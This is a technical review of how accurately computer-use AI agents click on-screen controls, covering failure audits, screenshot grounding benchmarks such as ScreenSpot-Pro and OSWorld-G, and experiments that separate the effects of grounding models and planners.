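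Comparisons are fairer between reviews with similar rules. Among reviews that recorded several causes per failure on OSWorld tasks, the share of failures with a grounding error was over 75% for GPT-4V, 53% for Agent S and about 34% for GPT-5.4-mini. Among reviews that recorded a single cause, the audit's 7.4% and the ACuRL agent's 11.9% are better compared with the 24.8% of failures that *WebVoyager* attributed to visual grounding in 2024. Depending on the pair, the later share is about a third to 70% lower. Comparing 7.4% with 75% suggests a tenfold drop, but it mixes a single-cause figure with a multiple-cause one.

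Even these pairs are imperfect. Agent S chose controls from a list, so it did not have to estimate coordinates. Choi and colleagues' definition excludes cases where the agent chose the wrong target, but Agashe and colleagues included them for Agent S. On the other hand, GPT-5.4-mini had up to 50 steps per task and GPT-4V only 15, so the newer model had more opportunities to misclick. *WebVoyager*'s category was wider than the later ones and included misread formulas.

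The mix of tasks also matters. In the audit, 75 of the 122 genuine failures came from web benchmarks, and Dong and colleagues do not break down the causes by benchmark. Grounding errors could therefore account for anywhere from zero to 19% of the 47 genuine failures on OSWorld, depending on how many of the nine grounding errors occurred there. It is also unclear from the audit whether the web agents gave coordinates or picked elements from a list. Picking from a list would have made coordinate errors rare.

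### Misclicks hidden in no-op repetition

The audit's largest category, no-op repetition, could include runs that began with a misclick. If an agent clicks the gap beside a button and repeats the click 20 times, the coordinate error came first. But a reviewer might decide that one miss was easy to recover from and that the decisive mistake was failing to notice it, and would then count the run as no-op repetition.

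Choi and colleagues instead told their AI judge to count repeated clicks on the correct target as grounding errors when the screen did not change. This rule catches misses that the audit may have classed as no-op repetition, but it can also count accurate clicks on an unresponsive button as grounding errors. The different rules may explain part of the gap between their figure and the audit's.

The audit's numbers do allow an upper bound. If all 36 cases of no-op repetition began as misclicks, the grounding share would be

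(9 + 36) / 122 = 45 / 122 ≈ 37%.

Grounding would narrowly overtake planning, which caused 43 failures, but only if at least 35 of the 36 cases had begun as misclicks. If half of them had, grounding would account for 27 of the 122 failures, or 22%.

The true number is probably well below the bound, because a click can land on its target and still change nothing if the button is disabled, the page is loading, or there is nothing to show. The agent that clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times may have hit the button every time, since the page had no results to display.

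Some misclicks may also be among the 20 planning loops. A reviewer could reasonably classify GTA1's search-engine loop as a planning loop, because its planner detected that nothing had changed but repeated the same step. If every planning loop and every no-op case had begun with a misclick, the share would reach 65 of 122, or 53%, but the audit contains no evidence of this.

The same calculation for Xue and colleagues' agent gives a minimum for the influence of other causes, because it counts every repetitive loop as a grounding error. This raises the grounding share of failures from 11.9% to 23.4%, which is still less than the share for either premature termination or knowledge and planning.

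In the single-cause reviews of 2026, misunderstanding, poor planning and failure to check results together caused more failures than misclicks did, unless nearly all the repeated actions in the audit began with a misclick. The reviews do not establish how far the share of failures caused by grounding errors has fallen since 2024. They also cannot show whether the click error rate fell, because they don't include the number of successful clicks.

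### What a like-for-like review would need

A direct comparison would apply the same rules to runs by an older and a newer agent on identical OSWorld tasks. Both agents would work from screenshots alone, with the same screen size and step limit. Reviewers would need complete recordings, including screenshots. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from their 150 runs, one AI judge changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13.

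The reviewers should not know which agent produced a run. They would first remove wrong verdicts, then record which control each click should have hit and which it did hit. From these labels they could calculate the share of failures that contained a misclick and the share that began with one. If they also labelled successful runs, they could calculate the click error rate.

For no-op repetition, researchers would have to check whether the first click in each series missed its target or landed on a control that did not respond. Dong and colleagues propose finding these series automatically by searching for repeated actions with no change on the screen between them. They have not tested this method against human labels, and they warn that it could mistake a slow page for a failed action.

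The samples would also have to be larger than most so far. With 122 failures, an estimate of 37% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish it from 75%, but not from 30%.

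## Tests of clicking on still screenshots

Tests on still screenshots count hits as well as misses, unlike reviews of failed runs. Each item pairs one screenshot with one instruction, such as "click the Export button", and the model answers with a single point. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test with very small targets, the best score without zooming or other tools rose from 18.9% in the 2025 paper that introduced the test to 92.7% in September 2026.

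### The in-the-box rule

An annotator draws a rectangle around the correct control, and a click counts as correct if it falls inside. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *SeeClick*, scored their test this way, and the later screenshot tests kept the rule. For N items, let (x_i, y_i) be the model's point on item i, and let the box run from l_i to r_i horizontally and from t_i to b_i vertically. Then

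accuracy = (1/N) × Σ h_i,

where h_i = 1 if l_i ≤ x_i ≤ r_i and t_i ≤ y_i ≤ b_i, and h_i = 0 otherwise.

In the earlier example, the "Export" button runs from x = 1500 to 1580 and from y = 40 to 70. Suppose "Export as template" begins at x = 1590, and a model tries to click "Export" four times.

| Predicted point | Where it lands | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (1540, 55) | Centre of "Export" | 1 |
| (1502, 42) | Corner of "Export" | 1 |
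| (1585, 55) | Gap, 5 pixels past the edge | 0 |
| (1660, 55) | Middle of "Export as template" | 0 |

The accuracy is 50%. A near miss and a click on a neighbouring button both score zero, so accuracy doesn't distinguish coordinate errors from element-selection errors.

The rule also scores all clicks inside the box the same, however precise they are. *OS-ATLAS* (2024) therefore adds a second measure, intersection over union, for models that output a rectangle. It divides the area that the predicted and true rectangles share by the total area they cover. If a model predicts a box for "Export" that is 40 pixels too wide on the right, the result is 2,400 / 3,600, or 0.67, but the in-the-box rule counts the prediction as fully correct because the centre of the predicted box is still inside the button.

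### ScreenSpot and its corrected version

Cheng and colleagues released ScreenSpot in January 2024 together with SeeClick, their model for finding controls. The test has 1,272 instructions, according to *GUI-Actor* (2025), on more than 600 screenshots from phones, desktop computers and websites. The targets are large, averaging 2.01% of the image according to Li, Meng and colleagues in *ScreenSpot-Pro* (2025), which on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen would be a square about 204 pixels wide. They also object that ScreenSpot's images are often cropped to one part of the screen, which makes the search easier.

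SeeClick had the best score at release, 53.4%. GPT-4V, the model in the 2024 OSWorld review, scored 16.2%. It missed about five targets in six even though the test required no planning or recovery from earlier mistakes.

Controls without text were harder to click accurately. SeeClick hit 72.2% of text targets on desktop screens but only 30.0% of icons and other widgets. On phones, the figures were 78.0% and 52.0%.

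Some of the misses were due to annotation errors. The OS-ATLAS team found errors in about 11.32% of ScreenSpot's items, or roughly 144, and published a corrected version with the same number of items, ScreenSpot-v2, in October 2024. The corrections changed scores only slightly. *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (Xie, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that SeeClick scores 55.1% on the new version and that the OS-ATLAS team's own model, OS-Atlas-Base-7B, went from 82.5% to 85.1%. When GPT-4o rewrote the instructions first, OS-Atlas-Base-7B reached 87.1%, the best result from the time of release.

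By May 2025 several models had passed 90% on ScreenSpot-v2. Jedi-7B, which Xie and colleagues trained, scored highest in the same comparison, at 91.7% without zooming. On desktop screens it hit 95.9% of text targets and 87.9% of icons, a gap of eight points, compared with about 41 for SeeClick.

OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, scored 70.5% overall on ScreenSpot-v2, but that average hides a large weakness on phones. Operator hit more than 90% of text targets on desktop screens and websites, but only 47.3% on phones.

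Qwen3-VL-32B Instruct, an Alibaba model, ranked first on LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot* page in May 2026 with 95.8%. It missed about 53 items, far fewer than the 144 faulty items in the original test. Either many of the faults were minor enough that a sensible click still counted as correct, or the developers used the corrected version under the old name. Either way, so few misses remain that the test can no longer distinguish between strong models.

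### ScreenSpot-Pro and its tiny targets

Li and colleagues wanted a test closer to professional work. They recruited people with at least five years' experience in a program and had them take screenshots during their normal routine and mark the target on the spot. At least two annotators then checked each item. The test has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as AutoCAD, Photoshop and MATLAB, and from Windows, macOS and Linux.

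The average target in ScreenSpot-Pro fills 0.07% of the screenshot. On a screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels, that is a square about 38 pixels wide, with less area than the "Export" button. Most of the screens are larger, up to 5,120 by 2,880 pixels according to *GUI-Libra* (2026), and many early models had to shrink them. SeeClick's underlying model works on images of 448 by 448 pixels, where an average target would be about 12 pixels wide. SeeClick scored 1.1% on the benchmark, and GPT-4o scored 0.8%, which is about 13 hits. Random clicking would score 0.07%, or about one hit.

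When the benchmark was released, the best model was OS-Atlas-7B, which scored 18.9%. Li and colleagues raised this to 48.1% with a search procedure in which GPT-4o suggests where to look and the software zooms in.

Icons were again much harder than text. Li and colleagues classed a target as an icon only if it had no text label, so finding one often requires knowing what a symbol means in a specialised program. The table shows accuracy by type of software for OS-Atlas-7B and for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which had the best score in Xie and colleagues' comparison a few months later. The target counts come from the *ScreenSpot-Pro Leaderboard* (2025).

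| Software | Targets (text / icon) | OS-Atlas-7B (text / icon) | Qwen2.5-VL-32B (text / icon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 177 / 53 | 33.9% / 5.7% | 76.3% / 37.7% |
| Scientific | 144 / 110 | 37.5% / 7.3% | 78.5% / 29.1% |
| Development | 154 / 145 | 33.1% / 1.4% | 74.0% / 21.4% |
| Operating systems | 107 / 89 | 27.1% / 4.5% | 55.1% / 27.0% |
| Creative | 198 / 143 | 28.8% / 2.8% | 61.1% / 13.3% |
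| Computer-aided design | 197 / 64 | 12.2% / 4.7% | 38.1% / 15.6% |
| All | 977 / 604 | 28.1% / 4.0% | 63.2% / 22.5% |

Icons account for only part of the difficulty. Three quarters of the targets in computer-aided design have text, yet both models had their lowest overall scores there. Qwen2.5-VL-32B hit text in office programs twice as often as in design programs. Scores also fell when Li and colleagues translated the instructions into Chinese. OS-Atlas-7B dropped only from 18.9% to 16.8%, but UGround lost more than half its score.

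### ScreenSpot-Pro scores up to September 2026

Later scores come from developers, who did not all test their models the same way. The largest difference is whether the model could use tools, for example to crop and enlarge part of the screenshot before answering. LLM Reference's *ScreenSpot-Pro* page lists a score from the French company H Company separately because the model located each target in three steps. LLM Stats' *ScreenSpot Pro* page lists GPT-5.2's score without specifying whether the model used tools. Claude Opus 4.8's score is from Anthropic's system card, as reproduced by jc-aiwiki. The newest scores are in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model that Fortune (2026) covered on September 3.

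| Date | Model | Score | Zooming or tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B | 18.9% | No | Li and colleagues |
| April 2025 | OS-Atlas-7B with GPT-4o | 48.1% | Zoom search | Li and colleagues |
| May 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 47.6% | No | Xie and colleagues |
| November 2025 | H Company's model | 78.5% | Three steps | LLM Reference |
| By May 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 86.3% | Not stated | LLM Stats |
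| 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 87.9% | Tools | jc-aiwiki |
| September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.9% | No | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87.3% | No | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 92.7% | No | OpenAI |

The rows without tools are the easiest to compare fairly. Their scores rose from 18.9% to 47.6% to 92.7% in about a year and a half, so the miss rate fell from 81.1% to 7.3%, by a factor of eleven. GPT-5.6 Sol scores nine points below the older GPT-5.2, probably because of a difference in tools rather than worse vision.

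Smaller differences in method remain. The official leaderboard uses greedy decoding, in which the model always outputs its most probable next piece of text. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort, and OpenAI's figure for Claude Fable 5 comes from Mythos, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic averaged Opus 4.8's results over five trials. For a score of 87% on 1,581 items, sampling error alone is about 1.6 percentage points either way, so the two Claude scores are effectively equal.

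OpenAI reports only an overall figure for GPT-6 Astra, with no separate figure for icons. The model missed about 115 targets in the test, which includes 604 icons. Even if all the missed targets were icons, it would have hit about 81% of the icons, compared with 4.0% for OS-Atlas-7B.

### OSWorld-G: fine positioning and missing targets

Xie and colleagues consider ScreenSpot-Pro's resolutions unnatural. Their test, OSWorld-G, uses ordinary-sized screenshots from agents' runs on OSWorld, whose original paper Xie also led. The test has 564 items, and annotators spent about half an hour on each. The targets range from whole buttons to the space between a word and the number next to it, where the model has to place a text cursor.

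The best model at release in May 2025, ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL, scored 62.9% without zooming. It hit 73.9% of text-matching targets but only 47.0% of those that needed fine manipulation, such as sliders, table cells and cursor positions. All 13 models in the comparison, including several that scored close to 90% on ScreenSpot-v2, were weakest at fine manipulation out of the four pointing skills.

In 54 items, the control named in the instruction is not on the screen, such as when the instruction is to open Firefox but the screenshot has no Firefox icon. The only correct answer is to decline, so a model that always clicks can score at most 510 out of 564, or 90.4%. Eight of the 13 models never declined. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined most often, in 21 cases, although its overall score was only 45.2%. Jedi-7B declined in four, even though its training data included more than 2.6 million pairs in which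 the instruction did not match the screenshot.

This weakness matters in a working agent because planners make mistakes. If the planner's instruction refers to a button that doesn't exist, a grounding model that never declines will click something else. More accurate targeting would not prevent this misclick.

Xie and colleagues also wrote a second version of every instruction that required no knowledge of the software. For example, "Open the filter function for search settings" became an instruction to click the button with a funnel icon to the right of the search settings bar. Scores were generally higher with the second version. The OS-ATLAS team had seen a similar effect on ScreenSpot, where UGround improved from 73.3% to 81.4% when GPT-4o first made the instructions more detailed. In both tests, some misses came from failing to identify the intended control rather than from clicking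 inaccurately.

These results predate the leading models of 2026, so they do not show whether those models have learned to decline.

### What one click on a still image leaves out

The instructions in these tests already state the step to take, so a high score does not mean that an agent will choose the right step. Li and colleagues left out planning and execution because running tasks in licensed professional software could have created legal problems. *MMBench-GUI* (2026) classifies ScreenSpot and ScreenSpot-Pro as tests of finding elements on static screenshots.

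The screen also never changes, so a model can take minutes to answer without penalty, and stale clicks cannot occur. The in-the-box rule would have counted a hit for the agent that missed the moving balloon in Chen and Wang's experiment. The model gets no screenshot after its click, so one that would notice and correct a miss scores the same as one that would repeat it 20 times.

Dragging requires a start point, an end point and a held mouse button. OSWorld-G includes sliders, but it checks only whether a point falls in the right region. An agent could pass one of these items and still fail to set a volume slider to 40%.

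Labeling errors matter more as scores rise. If 2% of ScreenSpot-Pro's boxes were wrong, that would be about 32 items, a small fraction of OS-Atlas-7B's misses but more than a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's.

Models may also have trained on similar material. Cheng and colleagues chose screenshots that were not in existing training sets, but their test has been public since January 2024. Jedi's training data included screenshots from agents' runs on OSWorld, which is also where OSWorld-G's images came from. Familiar programs and layouts could raise a score even if no test item appeared in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OPENCUA*, kept the tasks in their training data from overlapping with OSWorld's. They also noticed that in recordings of people at work, the mouse pointer may already be resting on the target just before a click, which could reveal the answer, so they took each screenshot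 from before the pointer began to move.

Finally, an agent's click accuracy during tasks can differ from its accuracy on these tests. If GPT-6 Astra hit 92.7% of its targets in ordinary work and never recovered from a miss, it would complete at most about 10% of tasks that need 30 clicks. OpenAI reports that the model scored 72.6%, with credit for partly completed tasks, on an offline version of OSWorld 2.0, where agents make hundreds of tool calls per task. The agent must be facing easier targets than ScreenSpot-Pro's, repairing many of its misses, or relying heavily on actions other than clicking. The test scores alone do not show how much each factor contributes.

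### Counting things and clicking them

A model can recognise what is on a screen and still fail to act on it correctly. *ROSE* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) measures this gap with grids of nearly identical characters, emoji or pictures, a few of which differ from the rest. In some tasks the model reports how many items are different. In others it "clicks" them by listing their rows and columns, sometimes only for those inside or outside a given region. Both kinds of task use the same images. One trained person passed 98.8% of the tasks.

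In ROSE, the model gives grid cells instead of screen coordinates, so ROSE does not measure aim in pixels. Its clicking tasks are stricter than its counting tasks because one wrong cell fails the whole test item, while two errors in a count can cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore ran an intermediate task with three of the nine models, which had to click every different item in the grid.

| Model | Count all | Click all | Click only those in a marked region |
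|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 80.3% | 67.1% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.8% | 86.5% | 64.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.8% | 91.8% | 84.3% |

All three models' scores dropped more when targets were limited to a marked region than when the task changed from counting items to locating them. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost six points when it had to give positions and another 22 when only some of the items were valid targets. In one example, a model clicked all four different items, although only two were inside the marked region. A similar mistake in an office program would be to select every customer's overdue invoices instead of one customer's.

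Answer formatting also caused failures. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 24.3% of ROSE's tasks, though it scored 87.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro with tools. More than half of its failed clicking answers broke the required format or were self-contradictory. Wang and colleagues switched off the models' extended reasoning where possible, so the result probably understates what the model can do in normal use.

Wang and colleagues paired counting and clicking tasks on the same region of the same image. When Qwen3.6-Plus had correctly counted zero items to click in a region, it correctly clicked nothing in only 18.3% of the paired clicking tasks. GPT-5.5 did so in 93.6%.

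## Experiments that isolate what made clicking more accurate

A new model usually differs from its predecessor in several ways, so rising scores on screenshot tests do not show what made clicking more accurate. Some experiments change only how the agent finds controls and keep the planner and tasks the same. The largest gain in task success came from using a specialised grounding model to choose the coordinates, which more than quadrupled one planner's success rate on OSWorld. Improving an already good grounding model usually added much less.

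### Positions as text, and numbered marks

In 2024, Xie and colleagues ran the same models on OSWorld with different inputs. Some runs added the accessibility tree, which gives each control's position. Others used numbered marks and the controls' names and text, but not their positions.

| Model | Screenshot only | Screenshot and tree | Numbered marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 5.26% | 12.17% | 11.77% |
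| GPT-4o | 5.03% | 11.21% | 4.59% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 5.40% | 5.10% | 7.79% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 5.80% | 3.48% | 1.06% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.42% | 4.41% | 6.72% |
| CogAgent | 1.11% | 1.32% | 0.99% |

The accessibility tree more than doubled the success rates of both OpenAI models. GPT-4V completed about 25 more of the 369 tasks with it. The tree also names every control, so better aim explains only part of the gain. GPT-4o did just as well with the tree and no screenshot (11.36%). GPT-4V improved most on everyday programs such as the browser and the email client, from 7.58% to 24.50%, but fell from 6.04% to 4.64% on tasks that involve several programs.

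Numbered marks helped GPT-4V, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro 1.5, but not the other three models. Xie and colleagues suspect that desktop screens have too many elements, such as spreadsheet cells, and that the boxes around them clutter the image. Some tasks also require acting on an unmarked point.

In *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 steps on web pages in which GPT-4V described the right action but chose the wrong mark. In 54% of them, the target had no mark and the model made one up. In the other 46%, the model found the target but linked it to the wrong label.

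Xie and colleagues also shrank the screenshots to between 80% and 20% of their original width and height. When GPT-4V worked from screenshots alone, its success rate rose with resolution. When the screenshots had numbered marks, it did better at 768 by 432 pixels than at full size, and did worse only at resolutions below that. Reading a label may take less detail than estimating a position, which would explain the difference.

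The test is weak evidence, though. It used 10% of the tasks, or about 37, and at GPT-4V's usual success rate from screenshots, the model would complete only about two of them. The model also had to give coordinates for the full-size screen while looking at a smaller image, so some of the loss may come from errors in converting coordinates rather than from missing detail.

### Perfect grounding as an upper limit

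Zheng and colleagues tested how much their web agent, SeeAct, could improve with better grounding by having people do the grounding. SeeAct uses GPT-4V to look at a screenshot and describe the next action in words. In the best automatic version, another model then shortlists 50 elements from the page's code, and GPT-4V picks one from multiple-choice lists. In the comparison version, a person reads GPT-4V's description and identifies the element it refers to.

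On 90 tasks on live websites, the automatic version completed 34 (37.8%) and the version with human grounding completed 46 (51.1%). Flawless grounding would therefore have prevented about 12 of the failures, and 44 tasks would still have failed. With so few tasks, the 13-point gap is uncertain by about 14 points either way, if we treat the two sets of runs as independent.

The gap was wider on longer tasks, as expected if errors accumulate. It was also wider for single steps. On saved copies of web pages, Zheng and colleagues counted a step as correct if the agent chose the reference element and the right operation. The agent got 33% to 42% of steps right with automatic grounding, depending on the test set, and 62% to 65% with human grounding.

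This upper limit applies only to GPT-4V's plans. A better planner would raise it, because a person who grounds each step can only carry out what the model proposes. A person may also understand a description too vague for any software to resolve, in which case poor planning causes part of the gap between human and automatic grounding. Because the automatic version chose from lists, the experiment mostly measures element-selection errors and provides little evidence about how accurately a model chooses pixel coordinates.

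### Training on millions of targets

General models were bad at giving coordinates partly because their training data included few screenshots paired with the positions of controls. Such pairs are easy to collect from web pages, because a page's code records what each element is and where the browser draws it.

*Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do* (2024) describes how its team built a set of 10 million elements to train a grounding model called UGround. For most of the set, the process was as follows:

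1. Software takes a web page from a public archive and records a screenshot, along with each element's box and its labels in the code.
2. A vision-language model looks at the element and writes descriptions that the code lacks, such as "hollow heart" for an icon.
3. Fixed rules add descriptions by position, such as "between element A and B" or "the input field labeled Birthday".
4. The grounding model receives the screenshot and a description, and learns to output the element's pixel coordinates.

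UGround hit 73.3% of the targets in ScreenSpot, compared with 18.3% for GPT-4o and 53.4% for SeeClick. A later version, UGround-V1-7B, used the same training data but started from the newer Qwen2-VL. It scored 86.3%, so the underlying model mattered as well as the data.

The *OS-ATLAS* experiments show the effect of training more clearly because they include the starting models' scores. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 42.9% on ScreenSpot before training on 13 million interface elements and 82.5% afterwards. InternVL-2-4B, which had no earlier training on software interfaces, rose from 4.3% to 70.1%.

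The OS-ATLAS team added desktop and phone software to its web page data. Its programs explored this software automatically, choosing controls from the accessibility tree and recording the positions of those on each screen. When the team trained on web pages alone, the model did poorly on other platforms. UGround is a partial counterexample because it hit 82.5% of ScreenSpot's desktop text targets without training on desktop screenshots. The projects used different starting models and descriptions, and UGround also had some Android data, so it is unclear how much desktop data a model needs.

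Web pages and accessibility trees provide few examples of fine manipulation, so Xie and colleagues generated some interfaces themselves for their Jedi models. A language model adapted sample code for standard components to made-up purposes, such as making a slider control an air conditioner. Software then rendered the result and recorded the exact position of each element. The team also extracted icons from program files and used design templates in which designers had already labelled each element.

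Training on this data and some older sets raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 31.4% to 54.1% on OSWorld-G, but only from 88.8% to 91.7% on the easier ScreenSpot-v2. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model on between 10% and 100% of the new data, keeping the number of training steps the same. Accuracy was still rising when they reached the full dataset.

### New grounding models under the same planner

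To test whether more accurate clicking on still screenshots leads to more completed tasks, several teams kept the planner and replaced the grounding model. On OSWorld, for instance, the OS-ATLAS team kept GPT-4o as the planner but replaced its coordinates with another model's.

| Planner | Change in grounding | Tasks | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Own coordinates to SeeClick | OSWorld | 5.0% | 9.2% |
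| GPT-4o | Own coordinates to OS-Atlas-Base-7B | OSWorld | 5.0% | 14.6% |
| GPT-4o | Own coordinates to Jedi-7B | OSWorld | 5.0% | 22.7% |
| GPT-4o | UGround to UGround-V1-7B | AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 32.8% | 44.0% |

GPT-4o's plans were evidently much better than its 5% success rate suggested. When Jedi-7B chose the coordinates, GPT-4o completed more than four times as many tasks within 15 steps, and raising the limit to 100 steps increased its success rate to 27.0%. Jedi's advantage over OS-Atlas may not be due to grounding alone, since each team wrote its own agent software. Jedi's training on OSWorld screenshots may also have helped.

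More accurate grounding did not always lead to a visible gain in tasks completed. Jedi-7B scores about three points higher than Jedi-3B on both OSWorld-G and ScreenSpot-Pro, but with GPT-4o as planner, Jedi-7B completed 22.7% of OSWorld tasks and Jedi-3B completed 22.4%. That difference is smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

*Agent S2* divides grounding among three tools. A vision model handles ordinary clicks. To select a passage of text, the planner supplies the passage's first and last words, and text-recognition software finds them on the screen. A third tool writes values directly into spreadsheet cells without clicking on them.

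On 65 OSWorld tasks, this division raised success from 27.7% to 30.8% with 15 steps and from 33.8% to 38.5% with 50, a gain of two and three tasks respectively. The team also tested having the agent revise its plan after every subtask instead of only after a failure, which added three tasks with 15 steps and four with 50. The experiments are too small to establish which change helped more.

### A reward for landing inside the box

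Most early grounding models learned by imitation. Each training example gave the centre of the control as the right answer, and training penalised the model for any other point. For the "Export" button in the earlier example, the centre is (1540, 55). A click near the button's corner also works, but the model would still be penalised for it.

Savarese, Xiong and Li (2025), in *GTA1*, instead used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training favours those that earn a higher reward. For each screenshot and instruction, the model outputs N points. Point n, at (x_n, y_n), earns the reward

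r_n = 1 if x_min ≤ x_n ≤ x_max and y_min ≤ y_n ≤ y_max, and r_n = 0 otherwise,

where the four limits are the edges of the control's box. This is the same rule that screenshot tests use for scoring. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

A_n = (r_n − mean of all N rewards) / standard deviation of all N rewards.

Suppose the model picks eight points for "Export" and two of them hit it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each hit gets A = +1.73 and each miss gets A = −0.58. Training makes the hits more likely and the misses less likely, but limits how far one update can shift the probabilities. If all eight points hit or all eight miss, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that example.

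The reward depends on accurate boxes. An animation or a slow page can misalign the recorded box with the control in the screenshot, and the model would then be rewarded for clicks that miss the control. Savarese and colleagues therefore ran a separate detector on each screenshot and discarded examples whose box did not overlap enough with anything the detector found.

They also tested more elaborate rewards with their smaller model.

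| Reward | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit only | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Hit, plus written reasoning first | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| Hit, plus predicting the whole box | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| All three | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

The simplest reward did best on two of the three tests. Making the model predict the whole box lowered its score on all three, perhaps because an agent only needs one point inside it.

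This comparison does not show how much reinforcement learning adds to imitation. The larger GTA1 model allows a rough estimate because it appears to start from OpenCUA-32B, which was trained by imitation. Further training raised the score from 55.3% to 63.6% on ScreenSpot-Pro, but only from 93.4% to 95.2% on ScreenSpot-v2. Some of that gain could come from the additional data rather than the reward.

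### More pixels

Shrinking a screenshot can erase the icons a model needs to click. LLaVA, the model family UGround was built on, originally took images 336 pixels wide, and later versions reached 772. UGround raised the limit to 1,344 by 1,344 pixels by splitting each screenshot into up to 36 tiles, which the model processes separately. In a comparison of fixed input sizes from 672 to 1,344 pixels, larger images generally improved accuracy on ScreenSpot.

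Wang and colleagues' OpenCUA models provide another comparison. One seven-billion-parameter model, built on Qwen2-VL, accepts images of up to about 0.83 million pixels. Another of the same size, built on Qwen2.5-VL, accepts up to about 12.8 million. A 3,840 by 2,160 screenshot fits into the second at full size, but the software has to shrink it to roughly 1,214 by 683 for the first.

The model with the higher resolution limit scored 50.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and the other scored 23.7%. Their scores were much closer on ScreenSpot-v2, which has larger targets, at 92.3% and 88.5%. This pattern is consistent with an effect of resolution, but the model with the higher limit also started from a newer model and had much more training, so resolution can't explain the whole gap.

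### Zooming

Zooming lets a model see small targets without needing larger input images. Suppose a screen is 3,840 pixels wide and the model takes images 1,280 pixels wide. Shrinking the whole screenshot to fit divides every length by three, so an icon 24 pixels wide shrinks to 8.

With zooming, the model first uses the small image to choose a region. The software then crops a 960 by 540 pixel piece from the original screenshot and enlarges it to 1,280 by 720, which widens the icon from 24 pixels to 32. This helps because the crop keeps all 24 pixels of the icon's original width, while the small image has only 8. The enlargement itself adds no detail.

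The model then gives a point (u, v) in the enlarged piece, and the software has to convert it back. If the piece's top left corner is at (x_0, y_0) on the screen, the click belongs at

x = x_0 + u × 960 / 1280 and y = y_0 + v × 540 / 720.

For example, if the corner is at (2400, 300) and the model outputs (612, 340), the click goes to x = 2400 + 459 = 2859 and y = 300 + 255 = 555.

Zooming also reduces how far the model's own errors move the click. An error of 5 pixels in the shrunken full screenshot puts the click 15 pixels off on the screen, so it misses the icon, which extends only 12 pixels from its centre. The same error in the enlarged piece puts the click less than 4 pixels off on the screen, so it hits the icon.

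Zooming in risks choosing the wrong region, which leaves the target out of the picture. If the model picks the right region 90% of the time and hits the target in 80% of those cases, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. A close-up can also hide the context needed to tell apart identical icons in two panels. Each zoom requires an extra call to the model.

A zoom search more than doubled OS-Atlas-7B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro without retraining, though GPT-4o's knowledge of the software probably contributed to the gain along with the magnification.

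### Changing the planner and the grounding model separately

Savarese and colleagues tested two planners with two grounding models, which shows the effect of each. The table shows success on the revised OSWorld with a limit of 100 steps.

| Planner | GTA1-7B | GTA1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| GPT-5 | 61.0% | 63.4% |

The larger grounding model scores 13.5 points higher on ScreenSpot-Pro, but it added only 2.3 points of task success with o3 and 2.4 with GPT-5. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 added about eight points with either grounding model. GPT-5 also took over selecting among the proposed actions, so the eight points include any improvement in selection.

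The planner's advantage did not carry over to WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows. Replacing o3 with GPT-5 raised the score by 1.3 points with the smaller grounding model and lowered it by 0.6 with the larger one. The larger grounding model added 3.3 points with o3 and 1.4 with GPT-5. The benchmark has only about 150 tasks, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

Jedi-7B's results also suggest that a better planner raises scores. With a limit of 100 steps, Jedi-7B reached 27.0% on the original OSWorld with GPT-4o as the planner and 51.0% on the revised version with o3. GTA1-7B with o3 scored about eight points higher on the revised version than on the original, so the easier benchmark probably explains about eight of Jedi's 24 extra points. The better planner would account for the other 16 or so.

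The later paper *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) varied the planning but kept the same model for clicking. The small Qwen3.5-4B carried out the actions, and Claude Opus 4.6 served as a manager that divided the work into subtasks. On 36 OSWorld tasks, the success rate was 25.0% without the manager and 27.8% when the manager made a single plan at the start. It rose to 47.2% when the manager could revise the plan during the task, and to 58.3% with a higher limit on planning rounds. Better planning explains only part of the gain, because a revised plan also gives the agent another chance after a misclick.

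### Where better grounding stops helping

A grounding model finds the control that the planner describes, so it cannot correct a description of the wrong one. This problem appeared in the UGround experiments when GPT-4o rewrote ScreenSpot's instructions. The rewriting helped the original UGround but lowered the score of the much stronger UGround-V1-72B from 89.4% to 84.5%, because for that model the planner introduced more errors than its extra detail prevented.

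The team also sampled 60 failures from each part of three benchmarks. Planning errors were the most common type on all three, and usually the planner had accurately described the wrong element. On ScreenSpot's phone and desktop screens, many failures were still grounding errors, often involving icons specific to one program, such as the payment app Zelle's stylised dollar sign.

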